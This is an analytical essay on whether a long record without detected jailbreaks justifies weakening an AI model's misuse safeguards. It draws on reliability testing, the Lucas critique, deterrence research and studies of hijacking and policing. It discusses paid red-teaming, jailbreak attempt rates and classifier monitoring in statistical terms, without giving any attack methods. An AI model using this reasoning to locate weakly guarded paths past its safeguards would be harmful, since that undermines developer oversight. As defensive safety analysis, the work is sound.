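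Knowledge beyond the clean record can support a stronger conclusion, but it has to be very strong itself. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that for a thousand failure-free hours of testing to leave an observer believing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test starts. A developer might point to its success with earlier models. If a method has worked in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it will work next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four successes out of four would give 83%, if the new model is similar enough to the earlier ones for the comparison to hold.

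Fixing faults as they turn up brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from about 289 to 1,054 units as testers found and fixed more faults. This less than fourfold improvement required almost twelve times as much total testing. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Jailbreaks may well follow the same pattern, with the easy ones found and fixed first and many obscure ones remaining.

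How much evidence a developer needs depends on the harm. For minor misuse, it may accept a success rate of 1%, which a few hundred good trials without a successful jailbreak can support. For biological weapons, it would want far stronger evidence. To be 95% confident from the clean record alone that the chance of a breach was below 1% a year, it would need about 300 clean years under the same conditions.

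In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made it feasible to run far more tests, but the doubt shifted to whether the tests could be trusted. Automated red-teaming has the same difficulty. A developer can run an enormous number of automated attacks, but the result is only as reliable as the automated judge that decides which answers were harmful.

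### The condition of unchanged use

All of these calculations are valid only if future use resembles past use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another.

An AI safeguard's environment includes its attackers, and that environment can change while the safeguard stays the same. Someone may publish a new technique, or the model may gain a capability that makes it worth attacking for the first time.

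Developers also keep changing the safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that only a long run without failures can give much confidence that it hasn't. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the record from June and July was still relevant, but it was weaker evidence about the new classifier than two months of using it would have been. Weakening a safeguard also changes the system, and it may change who attacks it as well.

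### What paid attackers add

Paying people to attack a safeguard provides much of the information that a quiet period doesn't. The developer knows that serious attempts were made, roughly how many hours they took and how skilled the attackers were. It can pay the same people to keep going for weeks, which tests the safeguard against long campaigns that casual users never attempt. It can also reduce copying by giving each team a different starting approach. Littlewood and colleagues raised this possibility for cooperating attackers, by analogy with engineers who have separate teams write the same program in different ways.

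Paid attackers can also help reveal unnoticed successes, because they know which of their attacks worked and the developer can compare their reports with what its monitoring detected. If the monitoring caught only half of the successes in the test, the developer has a rough value for *d* and a reason to distrust its clean record in ordinary use. Littlewood and colleagues suggested a similar correction, in which a system's owner learns from testing how far to discount their own optimism. They also proposed experiments with "tame" attackers, using interviews and recordings of system activity to learn how much effort each attack took.

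Suppose 20 experienced people each attack a safeguard for 150 hours and none succeeds. If breaches occur at a constant rate, those 3,000 hours put the upper bound at one breach per 1,000 hours of similar attack. This is much stronger evidence than a year in which nobody seriously tried, but it may not be enough against a well-funded opponent. Ten equally skilled specialists at a state laboratory would spend about 20,000 hours on the attack in a year and, at the upper bound, could expect about 20 breaches.

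## Why does the record not carry over to weaker safeguards?

A developer could know exactly how well its present safeguards work and still be badly wrong about weaker ones, because people may behave differently once the safeguards change. Economists ran into this problem with the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas argued that governments could not permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation, although both the pattern and the large statistical models economists used for forecasting suggested that they could.

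### How the Phillips curve breaks

In Lucas's explanation, sellers see the price of their own product at once but have to guess what is happening to prices in general. When a seller's price goes up, the cause may be stronger demand for the product, which is a reason to produce more, or a rise in all prices, which isn't. The seller can't tell which it is, so they assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. A burst of unexpected inflation therefore raises output across the economy, and unemployment usually falls when output rises.

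In simplified form, Lucas's equation is:

output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here *k* measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1% above trend, and in a year with no inflation it will be 1% below. An economist who plots many such years will find a line on which each extra percentage point of inflation comes with 0.5% more output.

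Now the government raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. The economist predicts from the line that output will stay 2% above trend. But people come to expect 6% inflation, so the extra output falls to 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0 while inflation stays high.

The economist's data were accurate, but they came from a period in which expected inflation hardly moved, so they didn't show its influence. Lucas pointed out that adding past inflation rates to the equation, an obvious check, would not have improved the fit or changed the conclusion. Policy can also change the slope of the line. If the government makes inflation more erratic, sellers learn to attribute price rises to general inflation, and *k* shrinks.

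Lucas's general argument was that an economic model consists of people's decision rules, and the best rule for a person depends on circumstances that policy affects, so a change in policy will change the model. Forecasters had achieved good forecasts partly by adjusting their equations whenever the errors began to run in one direction. Lucas praised these forecasts, but they were no reason to trust the same equations to predict the effects of a policy that nobody had tried. The Phillips curves of the time roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but missed the shift in the curve that the inflation led to.

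These errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit would increase investment, assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to disappear have a reason to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that if a credit typically lasted one year and then went away for five, this difference in expectations alone could make its effect about 4.5 times as large as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied.

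Like the economist's line, a clean record is a guide only to the policy that produced it.

### Patterns that last because nothing has changed

Economists had worked on this problem for decades before Lucas. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch discussed it in a memorandum for a 1938 conference in Cambridge. Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from Frisch in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), using it to mean a relation's ability to keep holding when other parts of the system change.

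Haavelmo gives the example of a car. By testing it on a flat, dry road, a driver could find a very accurate relationship between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. The driver could use this relationship to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but would learn nothing from it about how the car works. The relationship could stop holding as soon as any working part changed. It has very little autonomy because it depends on many other things staying the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because they hold whatever happens to the rest of the car.

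How long a pattern persists depends on which changes actually occur, while its autonomy, which is a matter of degree, depends on which changes it could survive. A fragile pattern can therefore last for decades if nothing disturbs it, and nobody can tell from its age alone that it is fragile. The absence of robberies at Fort Knox is very persistent, but it would probably not survive the removal of the guards.

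Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data comes from changes in that factor. A factor that never varied has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. If the guards at Fort Knox were equally strong in every year on record, a statistician would find no relationship between guards and robberies. Likewise, a developer that has always run its strongest model behind the same classifiers would find no relationship between classifiers and jailbreaks in that model's record.

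Lucas named Jacob Marschak among his forerunners. Marschak's 1953 chapter appeared in a series from the Cowles Commission, a research group that set out to bring mathematics and economics together. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, describes the idea of "policy invariant" parameters, quantities that stay the same when policy changes, as part of the group's lasting legacy. Lucas thought the best candidates were people's tastes and the available technology. In the Phillips curve example, sellers' willingness to work more now and less later might be much the same under any government.

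Anyone forecasting misuse under weaker safeguards therefore has to look beyond the record and consider what attackers want, what they must spend or risk in an attempt, and how likely they are to succeed.

### A model of attempts and successes

Let *s* stand for the strength of the safeguards, *N*(*s*) for the number of attempts people make against them, and *p*(*s*) for the chance that one attempt succeeds. Then:

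expected successes = *N*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

Weaker safeguards block less, which raises *p*, and may also deter less, which would raise *N*. A forecast based directly on the record assumes that the product *Np* stays the same. A more careful forecaster might allow for a higher *p* but still assume that *N* won't change.

To work out *N*, the model needs a rule for when people try. Durlauf and Nagin state the standard one in the economics of crime: a person commits a crime if the expected benefit exceeds that of not committing it. For a jailbreak, a simple version is that a person tries when

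*p* × *v* > *c*

where *v* is the value of success to that person and *c* is the cost of trying. The cost includes time and money as well as the risk of a ban or an arrest.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 potential attackers, 20 always try, whatever the odds. The other 980 follow the rule, with a cost of 1 and the value they place on success spread evenly from 0 to 100. Under strong safeguards, *p* is 0.1%, so none of the 980 tries, because an attempt would be worthwhile only for someone who valued success at more than 1,000. The expected number of successes from the 20 persistent attackers is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, so the chance of a clean record is about 98%.

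Suppose the developer weakens the safeguards until *p* is 10%. If it assumes there will still be 20 attempts, it will forecast two successes. It may find that acceptable in return for blocking far fewer harmless requests. But an attempt is now worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than 10, which is nine-tenths of the 980, or 882 people. With the original 20, that makes 902 attempts and about 90 successes. The table gives the results for some levels in between.

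| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | Successes forecast if attempts stay at 20 | Successes expected when people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 510 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 804 | 1 | 40.2 |
| 10% | 902 | 2 | 90.2 |

At the 10% level, 88 of the 90 expected successes come from people who made no attempts under the strong safeguards, so those people would not appear in the developer's records.

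In the 1% row, each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed as at 0.1%, but nobody new tries, and the chance of another clean period is still about 82%. The developer might conclude that attackers don't respond to safeguards at all. If it then allowed *p* to double to 2%, 490 more people would try, and the expected number of successes would rise about fiftyfold. The jump is sudden because everyone in the example faces the same cost and nobody's value exceeds 100. Costs and values would vary more among real attackers, so the increase would probably be more gradual.

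Softer penalties can have a similar effect even when each attempt is just as likely to fail. In the 1% row, suppose that what people expect to lose by trying is halved, for instance by replacing bans with warnings. An attempt is then worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than 50. The number of attempts rises from 20 to 510, and expected successes rise from 0.2 to 5.1, although the refusals and classifiers have not changed.

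### Changes that attackers have to discover

People decide whether to try based on what they believe *p* is. If the developer weakens its safeguards without telling anyone, attackers may go on believing that *p* is 0.1%. In that case, only the usual 20 will try at first. If *p* is really 10%, the expected number of successes is two, but there is a 12% chance that nobody succeeds and the record stays clean for another period of the same length. Once somebody succeeds and the news spreads, the other 882 have a reason to try too. A month without observed jailbreaks after an unannounced change is therefore weak evidence that the new level is safe.

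Lucas considered the same problem for governments. When people understand a policy change in advance, economists have some hope of forecasting the response. When a government changes course without explanation, people catch on gradually, and he thought their response would be unsystematic and impossible to predict statistically. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This is awkward advice for a developer, which would normally want attackers to know as little as possible about where its safeguards are weak. Secrecy may reduce the number of attempts for a while, but it also makes the eventual number harder to forecast.

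### What strong safeguards hide

One might hope that a long clean record would at least show that few people want to misuse the model. Under strong safeguards it shows almost nothing of the kind. Compare a world in which 20 people try with one in which only two do:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a clean record if 20 people try | Chance of a clean record if 2 people try |
|---|---|---|
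| 0.1% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 81% |

Suppose an observer initially thinks the two worlds are equally likely. After a clean period under the strong safeguards, the probability that only two people are trying rises from 50% to about 50.5%. Under the weak safeguards, a clean period would raise it to about 87%. To learn as much from the strong safeguards, the observer would need about 105 clean periods in a row, even if every success were detected.

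A clean record, however long, provides no evidence about whether the safeguards are deterring anyone. In the worked example, 980 people make no attempts while *p* is 0.1%, so the chance of a clean record would be the same if they did not exist. Yet these people would account for nearly all the misuse if the safeguards were much weaker.

A developer can learn more by counting failed attempts as well as successes. If it detects 20 serious attempts, it can rule out the possibility that there were only two. This is a good reason to keep monitoring blocked requests, but the count leaves out people who considered misusing the model and didn't try because they thought it wouldn't work.

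Military analysts have the same difficulty with deterrence. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from a research institute in The Hague, compares the problem to working out why a dog did not bark. An enemy that does not attack may have been afraid to, but it may also have had no wish to attack, no means of doing so, or some unrelated reason to hold back. Anthropic expected few people to attack its classifiers, but that expectation also leaves their reasons unclear. The reasons matter because people who were indifferent would remain so without the classifiers, while people who feared failure would no longer have that reason to hold back.

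### Why the visible attackers are unrepresentative

Studying the people who do try can also mislead, because they are not a random sample of the people who might. In the late 1980s, researchers in international relations argued over how often threats prevent war. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which one country had threatened another and a third had promised to defend the target, and found that the defender's threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same evidence, accepted only ten cases as genuine tests of deterrence, and counted at most two successes.

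Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traced much of this disagreement to how crises begin. A state that expects strong resistance will usually leave its rival alone, so there is no crisis for historians to study. A state that issues a challenge anyway probably wants something badly enough to accept a war, and further threats are unlikely to stop it. Among the crises that do occur, the most believable threats should therefore fail most often. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases in which the threats were not very believable, so the cases they kept were those in which threats tend to fail.

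In 1914, Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight rather than accept its demands. Serbia's mobilisation was an entirely believable threat, but it made no difference because the Austrians had already allowed for it. By contrast, German diplomats had not expected American resistance when Germany pressed Venezuela over unpaid debts, which led to a dispute with the United States in 1903. When the United States gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration. Fearon doubts that Theodore Roosevelt was really prepared to go to war, but this weaker threat worked because Germany was less determined than Austria-Hungary.

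Fearon argues that making a threat more believable should still help in any given crisis, but that most of the benefit comes earlier, from deterring challenges before anyone makes them. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* tested a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and found results consistent with this kind of selection.

A developer could make Lebow and Stein's mistake with its own logs. In the worked example, the only people it sees under strong safeguards are the 20 who always try, and it sees them because nothing deters them. The people who do respond to penalties are among the 980 it never sees. If the developer made its penalties harsher, all 20 would carry on, and it might wrongly conclude that penalties are useless and can be removed.

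In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) criticized the use of historical crises to show that deterrence fails, and considered the tests in that literature "so biased as to be useless". Even deciding what to count was difficult. When China shelled the island of Quemoy in 1958, one study counted it as a success for deterrence, another as a failure, and a third left it out because the crisis was not acute enough.

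They also described an error caused by including too many cases. Suppose an alliance appears to reduce the risk of war between pairs of countries by 10%. If half of those pairs never had hostile intentions, the alliance made no difference to them, and the reduction among the rest must be about 20%. Most users of an AI model have no interest in weapons or cybercrime, so if a developer averages a safeguard's effect over all users, it will look tiny even if the safeguard deters nearly everyone who would otherwise have tried.

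### Treating an opponent like the weather

Anyone who extrapolates from a clean record treats misuse as a natural hazard, like rain. The chance of rain does not depend on how many people carry umbrellas, so past weather is a sensible guide when deciding whether to buy one. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls reasoning this way about a rational opponent the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. He then had to consider what other people might do, and he began to fortify his house.

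Tsebelis's main example is speeding. Drivers want to speed when there are no police, and the police want to patrol only if drivers are speeding. Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding when the police are absent and loses 4 when they are present. A driver who speeds then breaks even on average if the police patrol 20% of the time. If they patrol more often, nobody speeds, and if they patrol less often, everyone does.

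The police also weigh gains and losses. Suppose they gain 3 from a patrol when a driver is speeding and lose 1 when nobody is. They break even when 25% of drivers speed. If fewer do, the police would rather stay at the station. The only stable outcome in Tsebelis's model is for 25% of drivers to speed and the police to patrol 20% of the time.

A higher fine then ends up reducing patrols without reducing speeding. If being caught costs a driver 9 instead of 4, drivers break even by speeding when the police patrol only 10% of the time, half as often as before. The higher fine discourages speeding at first, but the police respond by patrolling less, and speeding returns to 25%.

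A developer that loosens its safeguards whenever its record is clean behaves like these police. Good behaviour leads to less enforcement, which leads to worse behaviour and then to more enforcement. The example also shows how little can be inferred from a clean record about similar policies. Police who patrolled 21% of the time would see no speeding, and at 19% they would see everyone speeding. Real drivers differ, so the change would be less abrupt, but a small cut in patrols could still turn a perfect record into a much worse one.

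Tsebelis concludes that reducing wrongdoing in the long run requires changing the enforcer's incentives. In the example, speeding falls if patrols become cheaper or if the police gain more by catching speeders. For AI, this would favour classifiers that block fewer harmless requests, because they cost a developer less to keep running in quiet periods. It would also favour making misuse more expensive for the developer whose model was involved.

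In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), an exchange about Tsebelis's article, William Bianco objected that the model should treat the game between the police and the public as a repeated one. This matters for developers because the cycle depends on the police relaxing whenever speeding falls. If the police could commit to patrolling 21% of the time whatever the record showed, speeding would stop with almost the same amount of patrolling. A developer that can resist weakening its safeguards in response to a clean record may be able to prevent jailbreaks in the same way.

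Lucas's method has a related gap, because it treats people as rational agents who respond to policy but takes the policy itself as given. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, notes that other economists had shown that the logic of Lucas's critique also applies to his own method, and recommends modelling the policymaker's choices too. A forecast of AI misuse would then include the developer's likely reaction to the misuse it found. If the developer would tighten the safeguards after the first few successes, the total might stay well below 90. That would be somewhat reassuring for ordinary cybercrime, but much less so for a weapon that could cause mass casualties the first time it was used.

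### How much the argument establishes

None of this shows that weaker safeguards would lead to disaster, because the figure of 90 successes depends entirely on invented values and costs. If trying costs 10 instead of 1, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is not worthwhile for any of the 980, and the forecast of two successes is correct. At a cost of 5, there would be 510 attempts and 51 successes. The record under the strong safeguards is the same in all three cases, with 20 attempts and 0.02 expected successes, so the developer cannot tell from it whether to expect two successes or 90.

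If safeguards are weakened, a forecast that assumes the number of attempts will stay the same will tend to be too low, because a better chance of success makes an attempt more attractive to anyone who considers the odds. By contrast, in Lucas's example of household spending, a forecast that ignores changes in behaviour can be too high or too low, depending on the policy. Some people may attack a system because it has a reputation for being unbreakable, and weaker safeguards could put them off, but they probably don't outnumber everyone else.

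A more serious doubt is whether people change their behaviour as much as Lucas supposed. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large social science index that cited the 1976 paper, and found "virtually no evidence" that confirmed the critique empirically. They also tested whether an equation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom stayed the same while the process behind one of its explanatory variables changed. The equation passed, and they report that numerous other studies had similar results for other economic relationships.

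Including people's expectations in a model does not guarantee that it will be more stable either. Estrella and Fuhrer compared forward-looking models, in which people anticipate the future, with models estimated from past behaviour alone. Some of the forward-looking models seemed less stable when monetary policy changed, and they fitted the data less well. Heckman calls the record of the wider effort to estimate quantities that stay stable when policy changes "at best, mixed", and says that economic data have yielded few such quantities.

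These findings suggest that not every pattern breaks when policy changes, but they are weaker evidence that attackers would ignore a change in safeguards. A typical household has little reason to rethink how much cash it holds when a central bank adjusts its methods, and may not notice the change. But the chance of success is one of the main considerations for someone thinking about a jailbreak, and people who share techniques online may hear of a weakness within days. Testing the critique also requires a period in which policy changed enough to make any response visible, and a developer whose strongest model has never run with weak safeguards has no such period.

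Heckman's verdict also limits the model of attempts and successes. If economists struggle to estimate stable tastes and costs from decades of data on ordinary households, nobody should expect precise estimates for would-be makers of biological weapons. The model shows which quantities matter, but its estimates will be only as good as the guesses they are based on.

Some relationships probably do carry over. The 20 people who always try will still try under weaker safeguards, so evidence about them remains useful. Whether a particular technique gets past a particular classifier is mostly a technical matter, and in Haavelmo's terms it is more autonomous than the number of people who will use the technique. Red-teaming with a loosened threshold can therefore estimate *p* but not *N*. Even the estimate of *p* may not last, because a larger crowd of attackers will find techniques the testers missed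 and share them.

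## What happens when guards are removed in other fields?

The forecast of 90 successful jailbreaks relied on invented attackers who know the odds and respond to them. Researchers have measured how real offenders respond to guards, mostly by studying hijackers, terrorists and car thieves. Most of these studies cover guards that arrived or moved, because governments add protection after a disaster much more readily than they remove it. If crime falls when guards arrive, it will probably rise when they leave, but not necessarily by the same amount or at the same speed.

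### Airport screening

US airlines had eight hijackings from 1961 to 1967 and 124 in the next five years, counting failed attempts. From 5 January 1973, the government required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. Only 11 more hijackings took place by September 1976, and the authorities caught every offender. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes tried to work out how much of this fall deterrence caused.

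Screening was not the only change. Air marshals had been flying on some routes since 1970, sentences had become longer, and in February 1973 Cuba, once the usual destination, agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Hijacking may also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Landes tested for a fad by using the number of hijackings abroad as a measure of it. In the model, half as many hijackings abroad in 1968–72 would have meant 15–19% fewer in the United States, while raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have meant 55–63% fewer.

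Landes then used the pattern up to 1972 to estimate how many more hijackings would have happened without universal screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. He estimated 41 to 60 in addition to the 11 that took place, although the paper's summary gives the upper figure as 67. This forecast is less exposed to the Lucas critique than most, because both the data and the prediction concern behaviour without universal screening. But the data are thin, since about half of the three-month periods in the study had no hijackings.

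Screening may have deterred even some apparently irrational people. Before 1973, 15 of 60 captured hijackers went to mental institutions, compared with two of 12 afterwards. If screening had deterred only the sane, the proportion should have risen. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, but the figures don't support the idea that disturbed offenders ignore the odds.

The searches were also expensive, and a guard that deters many attacks can still cost more than it is worth. Landes estimated that preventing one hijacking cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million, not counting passengers' time.

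### Attackers who change their methods

Airport screening led some would-be hijackers to choose other targets. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. A study that counted only hijackings would therefore have overstated the benefit of the detectors.

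Displacement can also make attacks more harmful. According to the NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of guarded facilities, there may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people increased.

Motive also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, a later study of hijackings, found that policy measures significantly affected non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. This is hard to reconcile with Enders and Sandler's result. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada, a government department, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The review did accept that metal detectors reduce hijackings, though some attackers may switch to other kinds of attack.

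### Police on the street

For a long time, researchers struggled to show that police reduce crime. In a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 found either no relationship between police and crime or more crime where there were more police, probably because cities with a lot of crime hire more officers. AI developers could produce the same pattern by putting their strongest safeguards on the models that attract the most misuse.

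A terrorist bombing in Buenos Aires gave researchers a way around this problem. On 18 July 1994, it destroyed Argentina's main Jewish centre and killed 85 people. A week later, the government put police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. They were there to prevent terrorism, so their locations did not depend on local car theft. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) covered 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods over nine months and compared car theft on the 37 guarded blocks with car theft on the rest.

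Guarded blocks had 0.081 fewer car thefts a month than expected from the comparison, a fall of about 75% relative to the average of 0.108 on blocks more than two blocks away. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found no reduction even one block from the guards. They therefore attributed the fall to deterrence rather than the arrest of thieves, which would have reduced theft across the neighbourhood.

After a bombing destroyed the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires in 1992, patrols paid more attention to prominent Jewish centres, but this surveillance gradually declined. In 1994, terrorists bombed one of those centres. Nobody knows whether continued surveillance would have prevented the second attack.

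Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, dispute the car-theft result. They argue that thieves may have moved around the corner, that guard duty may have taken police away from other blocks, and that a parking ban outside the protected buildings left fewer cars to steal. They divided the unguarded blocks into 557 near a protected building and 279 further away, and matched blocks with the same history of theft. Theft rose on the near blocks relative to the guarded ones, while theft on the far blocks was indistinguishable from theft on the guarded ones. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but they conclude that the data do not support firm inferences.

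Displacement is hard to detect because the displaced thefts would be spread over many blocks. By a rough calculation, guards prevented about three thefts a month across the 37 guarded blocks. If all of those thefts had moved to the 557 near blocks, each near block would have had about one extra theft every 15 years.

### Cities that withdrew their police

In October 1972 the police department in Kansas City, Missouri, stopped routine patrols in five of its beats for a year. It kept the usual single car in five similar beats and doubled or tripled patrols in another five. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) found no significant differences in burglary, car theft, robbery or vandalism among the three groups. Residents' fear of crime did not change either.

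This is a counterexample to the assumption that weakening a guard always brings more crime. A city removed routine patrols that most police officers considered essential, and researchers detected no harm. But the removal was only partial. Officers still entered the five beats to answer calls and patrolled their edges, and specialist units carried on as before. Ordinary patrols may also have been a weak guard, because officers spent about as much of their free time on duty on things unrelated to police work as on driving around, so a thief might not have noticed that the patrols had stopped. With only five beats in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

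Kelling and colleagues warned against treating the result as support for withdrawing police altogether. The department checked the crime figures every week and had agreed to suspend the experiment if crime rose noticeably in a beat without patrols, but it never had to do so.

Crime has sometimes risen sharply in cities that lost nearly all their police. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, and reported robberies in Copenhagen went from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement, where the culprit is usually obvious once someone discovers the crime, rose much less. When Montreal's police went on strike on 7 October 1969, people were robbing banks and looting shops within hours. Neither case isolates the effect of losing the police, because Denmark was under wartime occupation and some of the violence in Montreal came from a dispute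 between taxi drivers and a limousine company.

Other strikes had less dramatic results. In *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, Pfuhl (1983) studied strikes in 11 American cities and found no consistent effect on reported crime. But reports are a poor measure during a strike, because victims have less reason to report a crime when there may be nobody to take the report.

London provides better evidence about temporary guards. After the bombings of July 2005, police sent many extra officers to central London for about six weeks. Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, found that crime fell there relative to outer London and rose again when the extra officers left. Donohue and colleagues also cite a report that street crime in London peaked in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when police had moved to guard possible terrorist targets. This is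 only a correlation, but it is consistent with crime rising when police leave an area.

### Guards that thieves cannot see

LoJack is a small radio transmitter that car owners can have hidden in their cars. If someone steals the car, the police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. Thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had one, so the device did not steer them away from any particular car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft nevertheless fell sharply where LoJack was available.

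The NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, reports that every three Lojack devices in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. Almost all of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. After Lojack arrived, car theft halved in Boston and fell by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, although these raw figures may partly reflect other causes. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to them.

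In Mexico, the same device worked as a visible guard because Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the programme, but thefts of other models did not clearly increase. This suggests that many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts and would travel to find them.

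Who benefits from a guard therefore depends on whether attackers can see it. Attackers who can tell which targets are guarded can go elsewhere, but hidden guards force them to worry about every target. An AI developer that announces strong classifiers on one model may send some attackers to another model. They have less reason to switch if any model might be monitored.

### The same argument in the Supreme Court

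For almost half a century, some American states and counties, mostly in the South, needed federal approval to change their voting rules. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 introduced this requirement, known as preclearance, to stop officials from inventing new ways to keep Black citizens from voting. Congress intended it to last five years but renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2006.

In *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder, Attorney General, et al* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the formula that determined which places needed approval. That ended preclearance in practice, although the nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting remained. The majority held that the formula relied on data from 40 years earlier. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Our country has changed," as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2013).

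Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2013) replied with a version of the Fort Knox argument in her dissent in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Eric H. Holder, Jr., Attorney General, et al*. She objected that the majority took the law's "very success" as a reason to make it dormant. She argued that ending preclearance while it was still working was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

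The umbrella differs slightly from Fort Knox because it blocks rain without deterring it, so its owner can see that it is still raining. Ginsburg could cite more than 700 proposed voting changes that the Justice Department had blocked as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006. Those attempts were direct evidence that some officials still wanted to do what the law prevented.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority rejected the argument about deterrence. It reasoned that if supporters of preclearance could always credit it for good behaviour, no record could ever be clean enough to count against the law. This is a fair objection to using the Fort Knox argument to defend a guard indefinitely, but it doesn't make a clean record any better as evidence. Both sides need other evidence, such as blocked attempts or comparable places without the guard.

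On the day of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that preclearance had blocked. North Carolina passed a broad set of voting restrictions within two months. A federal appeals court struck them down in 2016, finding that legislators had deliberately targeted Black voters.

The effect on voting itself is less clear. In *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, Komisarchik and White found that the end of preclearance did not reduce overall turnout among Black and Hispanic voters in the elections they studied, possibly because campaigns responded to the new rules by working harder to get people to vote. But the Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) found that the racial gap in turnout grew about twice as fast in places that had needed preclearance as in similar places that had not.

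Both findings could be correct, since minority turnout can hold steady while white turnout rises. The findings suggest that attempts can increase much faster than measurable harm. Turnout is also a narrow measure, because preclearance covered matters such as the drawing of electoral districts, which can weaken a group's influence without stopping anyone from voting.

### The size, speed and direction of the response

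Ordinary changes in policing tend to have moderate effects on crime. *The Effect of Police on Crime*, which covers US cities from 1960 to 2010, estimates that 10% more police reduces the total cost of crime by about 5%. In London in 2005, 10% more police activity reduced crime by 3–4%. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* finds that crime in Washington, D.C., fell by about 7% on high-alert days, when the city had more police on duty.

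These estimates are a poor guide to what happens when guards are removed entirely. Scaled up, the figure for US cities implies that losing every officer would raise crime by about half. Robberies in Copenhagen rose about tenfold, which is still a much larger increase after a generous allowance for the effects of the occupation.

How quickly offenders respond depends largely on how fast news reaches them. In August 1994, the first full month of guarding in Buenos Aires, car theft also fell one block away from the protected buildings. That effect then vanished, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky speculate that thieves had needed time to realise that the guards never left their posts. Hijackers took longer to stop choosing Cuba. In 1969, 96% of them tried to get there, but the share fell to 25% by 1972 as Americans learned, partly from hijackers who had come home, how Cuba treated them.

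People can copy a single success faster than that. In late 1971 a hijacker using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and was never found. Seventeen people then tried a similar crime and failed, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* also found that hijackings became more frequent after several had succeeded close together.

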